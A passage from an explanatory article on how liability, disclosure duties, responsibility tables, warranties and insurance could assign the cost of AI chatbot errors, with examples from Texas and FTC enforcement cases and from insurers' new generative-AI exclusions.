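Liability can also discourage disclosure. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to deter developers from investigating and revealing their models' risks. If a provider measures an error rate of 5%, its opponents can use that figure as evidence, and the provider can avoid creating that evidence by not measuring. Ramakrishnan proposes regulating in advance, with government bodies or neutral outside experts making sure that developers investigate properly. Public benchmarks already provide a little outside scrutiny. Google's tests, for example, showed that grounding dropped from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. But outsiders can usually test a model only after its release, when some builders are already using it.

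### When an advertised rate becomes a duty

Some companies voluntarily advertise an error rate, which a regulator can then ask them to prove. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises and drafts clinical notes. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which is the same limit.

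The Texas attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate" and settled with the company in September 2024. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. According to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), state law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none. Instead it accepted duties for five years. It may not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, and it must tell hospitals about its products' known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks. If it advertises a rate, it must explain clearly what the rate means or have an outside auditor substantiate it, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could end the agreement on request after as little as one year.

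Such a low rate is very hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one note in 100,000 contains a severe error, a company would have to check about 300,000 notes and find none. At three minutes each, that would take 15,000 hours. Software could do the reading faster, but someone would then have to measure how many errors the software missed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, has brought similar cases. The company Workado advertised a tool as "98 percent" accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, little better than chance. Workado did not have to pay a monetary penalty, according to the law firm Benesch. But the FTC's final order requires the company to have "competent and reliable evidence"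 for any such claim when it makes it, keep that evidence, and file four annual compliance reports.

The words "at the time" matter for a product built on someone else's model. If the shop's software firm has "98% accurate" on its website, it repeats the claim to every visitor. After a model update, its old test results may no longer support the number, so the firm would have to test again or take the claim down. The outdated page could also cause a problem, because comparing answers with the shop's documents can show that the chatbot follows them, but not that its answers are true.

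Sayyed (2026), in comments to the FTC for the think tank TechFreedom, lists three more cases about AI performance claims, against DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Evolv Technologies. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether the tool's work matched a human lawyer's.

The FTC is much less interested in false answers from a company that made no specific promise. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, it said that AI companies' marketing and the nature of their products lead consumers to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company could deceive consumers by secretly steering answers towards some other goal. But *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (Inside Privacy, 2026) reports that the proposal treats hallucinations as technological limitations that generally don't raise the same concerns. Holland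 & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach", in which the FTC still pursues false statements about what AI products can do but has cut back enforcement over their actual capabilities.

Cautious companies can easily avoid this kind of enforcement by not publishing an error rate. Pieces took on its duties because it had advertised a rate, and a rival that promised only "reliable" notes would have given Texas much less to investigate. A rule requiring every company to publish a rate would remove that advantage.

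### Write down who does what

Cloud computing companies faced a similar problem earlier and answered it with *shared-responsibility tables*. Amazon, for instance, secures its data centres and the systems that run them, while the customer secures its own data, passwords and settings. Microsoft has published a version for AI that divides tasks between the platform, the application and its use. A table about facts for the furniture shop might begin like this:

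| Task | Provider | Software firm | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model updates | Announces them and keeps the old version available | Retests before switching | Confirms the right answers |
| Outdated pages | None | Removes deleted pages from the document store | Reports every policy change |
| Unsupported claims | Reports how often the model makes them | Runs the check and sets its cut-off | Reads a sample of replies |

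Such a table could help because errors can slip through when each company expects another to check for them. It has a row for each of the three errors, and an empty box would show before launch that nobody had taken on a task. This is the only proposal that would make the shop and the firm discuss the old page before a customer complained.

A table of responsibilities is easy to write, but it may not change who pays for errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a contract can divide a loss between provider and deployer but gives nothing to the person harmed. The strongest company can also write the table to suit itself. Providers' current terms leave the evaluation of outputs to the customer, and a table they wrote would probably do the same. A standard table from an industry body could reduce this problem, as could a contract that makes a company pay when it neglects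 the duties assigned to it.

The tables are now standard in cloud computing, but customers still make mistakes with the tasks assigned to them. In 2019 a hacker got through a badly configured firewall at Capital One, a bank that used Amazon's cloud, and obtained data on about 100 million Americans. The table had made clear that configuring the firewall was the bank's job, and a US regulator fined the bank $80 million.

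### Sell a warranty or insure the answers

A company that trusts its product can promise a level of accuracy and pay if the product falls short. The providers' standard contracts contain no such promise, but the shop could ask its software firm for one. The firm might, for example, promise to return a month's fees if more than 2% of the product's answers to an agreed list of 300 questions are wrong.

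If the firm's chatbot had a true error rate of exactly 2%, it would fail this test by chance about 39% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, it would fail about 3% of the time. A careful firm would therefore promise 2% only if it expected to achieve about 1%, and the warranty would encourage it to test the chatbot before signing.

Which errors the warranty covers depends on the list of questions. The list would catch the error caused by the update if the firm ran it again afterwards, and the invented claim if one of the questions happened to prompt it. It would catch the old page only if someone at the shop had written the right answers from the current policy rather than copying them from the website.

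Insurance can cover losses that a small firm couldn't afford, and an insurer that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to ask about testing first. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy from the start-up Armilla that covers legal claims over underperforming AI tools. It pays only if the tool's performance has fallen below what the insurer initially expected. Armilla's example was a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%, which tripled its mistakes.

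Such a policy works well for a bad update. It might not cover the occasional invented claim, which is part of the expected 5%. If the shop's page was already out of date when the insurer measured the chatbot, those errors would also count as normal. If the page went out of date later, the insurer might argue that the shop caused the drop.

Most of the recent movement has been towards covering less. Companies could previously hope that their ordinary policies covered AI because nothing in them excluded it. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers now increasingly define what they cover, more commonly through exclusions than through new protection. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

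| Form | What it removes from a business's general liability insurance |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which can include defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work |

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the exclusions' definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system able to create "content or responses", regardless of why an answer was wrong. If a clinic's webpage gave an outdated dose and a patient was injured after reading it, a policy with this exclusion might pay. If the clinic's chatbot had repeated the same page, the insurer could argue that the injury arose from generative AI and refuse to pay.

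These forms matter less for the sofa, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a purely financial loss. The software firm would have to rely on its *errors and omissions* policy, which covers mistakes in professional services. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for this and other types of policy. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it excludes claims over content created or spread with AI, and even claims over a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A consultancy with this exclusion could lose its cover because a subcontractor used a chatbot.

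It is still unclear how many insurers will use the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the three forms. He told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. He argued that without such exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure a business at all. The lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would cover AI for a higher premium because businesses now use it everywhere.

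Some existing policies may also help a company accused of exaggerating its product's accuracy. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists directors' and officers' insurance and cyber insurance as possible cover for regulatory investigations into overstated AI capabilities. Legal scholars disagree about how far insurance can make AI safer. *Mapping AI Policy* cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who see clear limits to it and argue for stronger transparency requirements instead. An insurer would struggle to set a sensible price without knowing how often the model is wrong.

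### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who would have to check | Who would pay | What it misses | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer answers for everything | The shop, usually through its software firm | The shop, for all three errors | The provider, which alone can repair the model | In a few rulings; customers or consumer groups won |
| Cheapest avoider pays | Whichever company a court would later choose | The shop for the old page; provider or firm for the other two | Errors that need work from two companies, and cases without logs | Not deliberately for AI |
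| Published rates and change notices | The provider measures and the firm retests | As now, unless secrecy shifts liability to the provider | The old page | Voluntarily, with uneven results; Texas imposed disclosure duties on one company |
| Written division of tasks | Each company, for its own tasks | As now, unless the contract attaches payments to the tasks | The customer, who isn't a party to it | Standard in cloud computing, where customers still neglect their share |
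| Warranty or insurance | The company that gives the warranty or buys the policy | That company or its insurer, up to a limit | Errors outside the test list or the policy | A few policies since 2025, while exclusions spread |

The proposals can be combined. If the shop had to pay for every false answer, it would have a reason to ask its software firm for a warranty. The firm would then want insurance, and its insurer would want the provider's error rates and the firm's logs before setting a price. The insurance might cost more than the chatbot saves, in which case the shop would go back to answering questions about returns by email.
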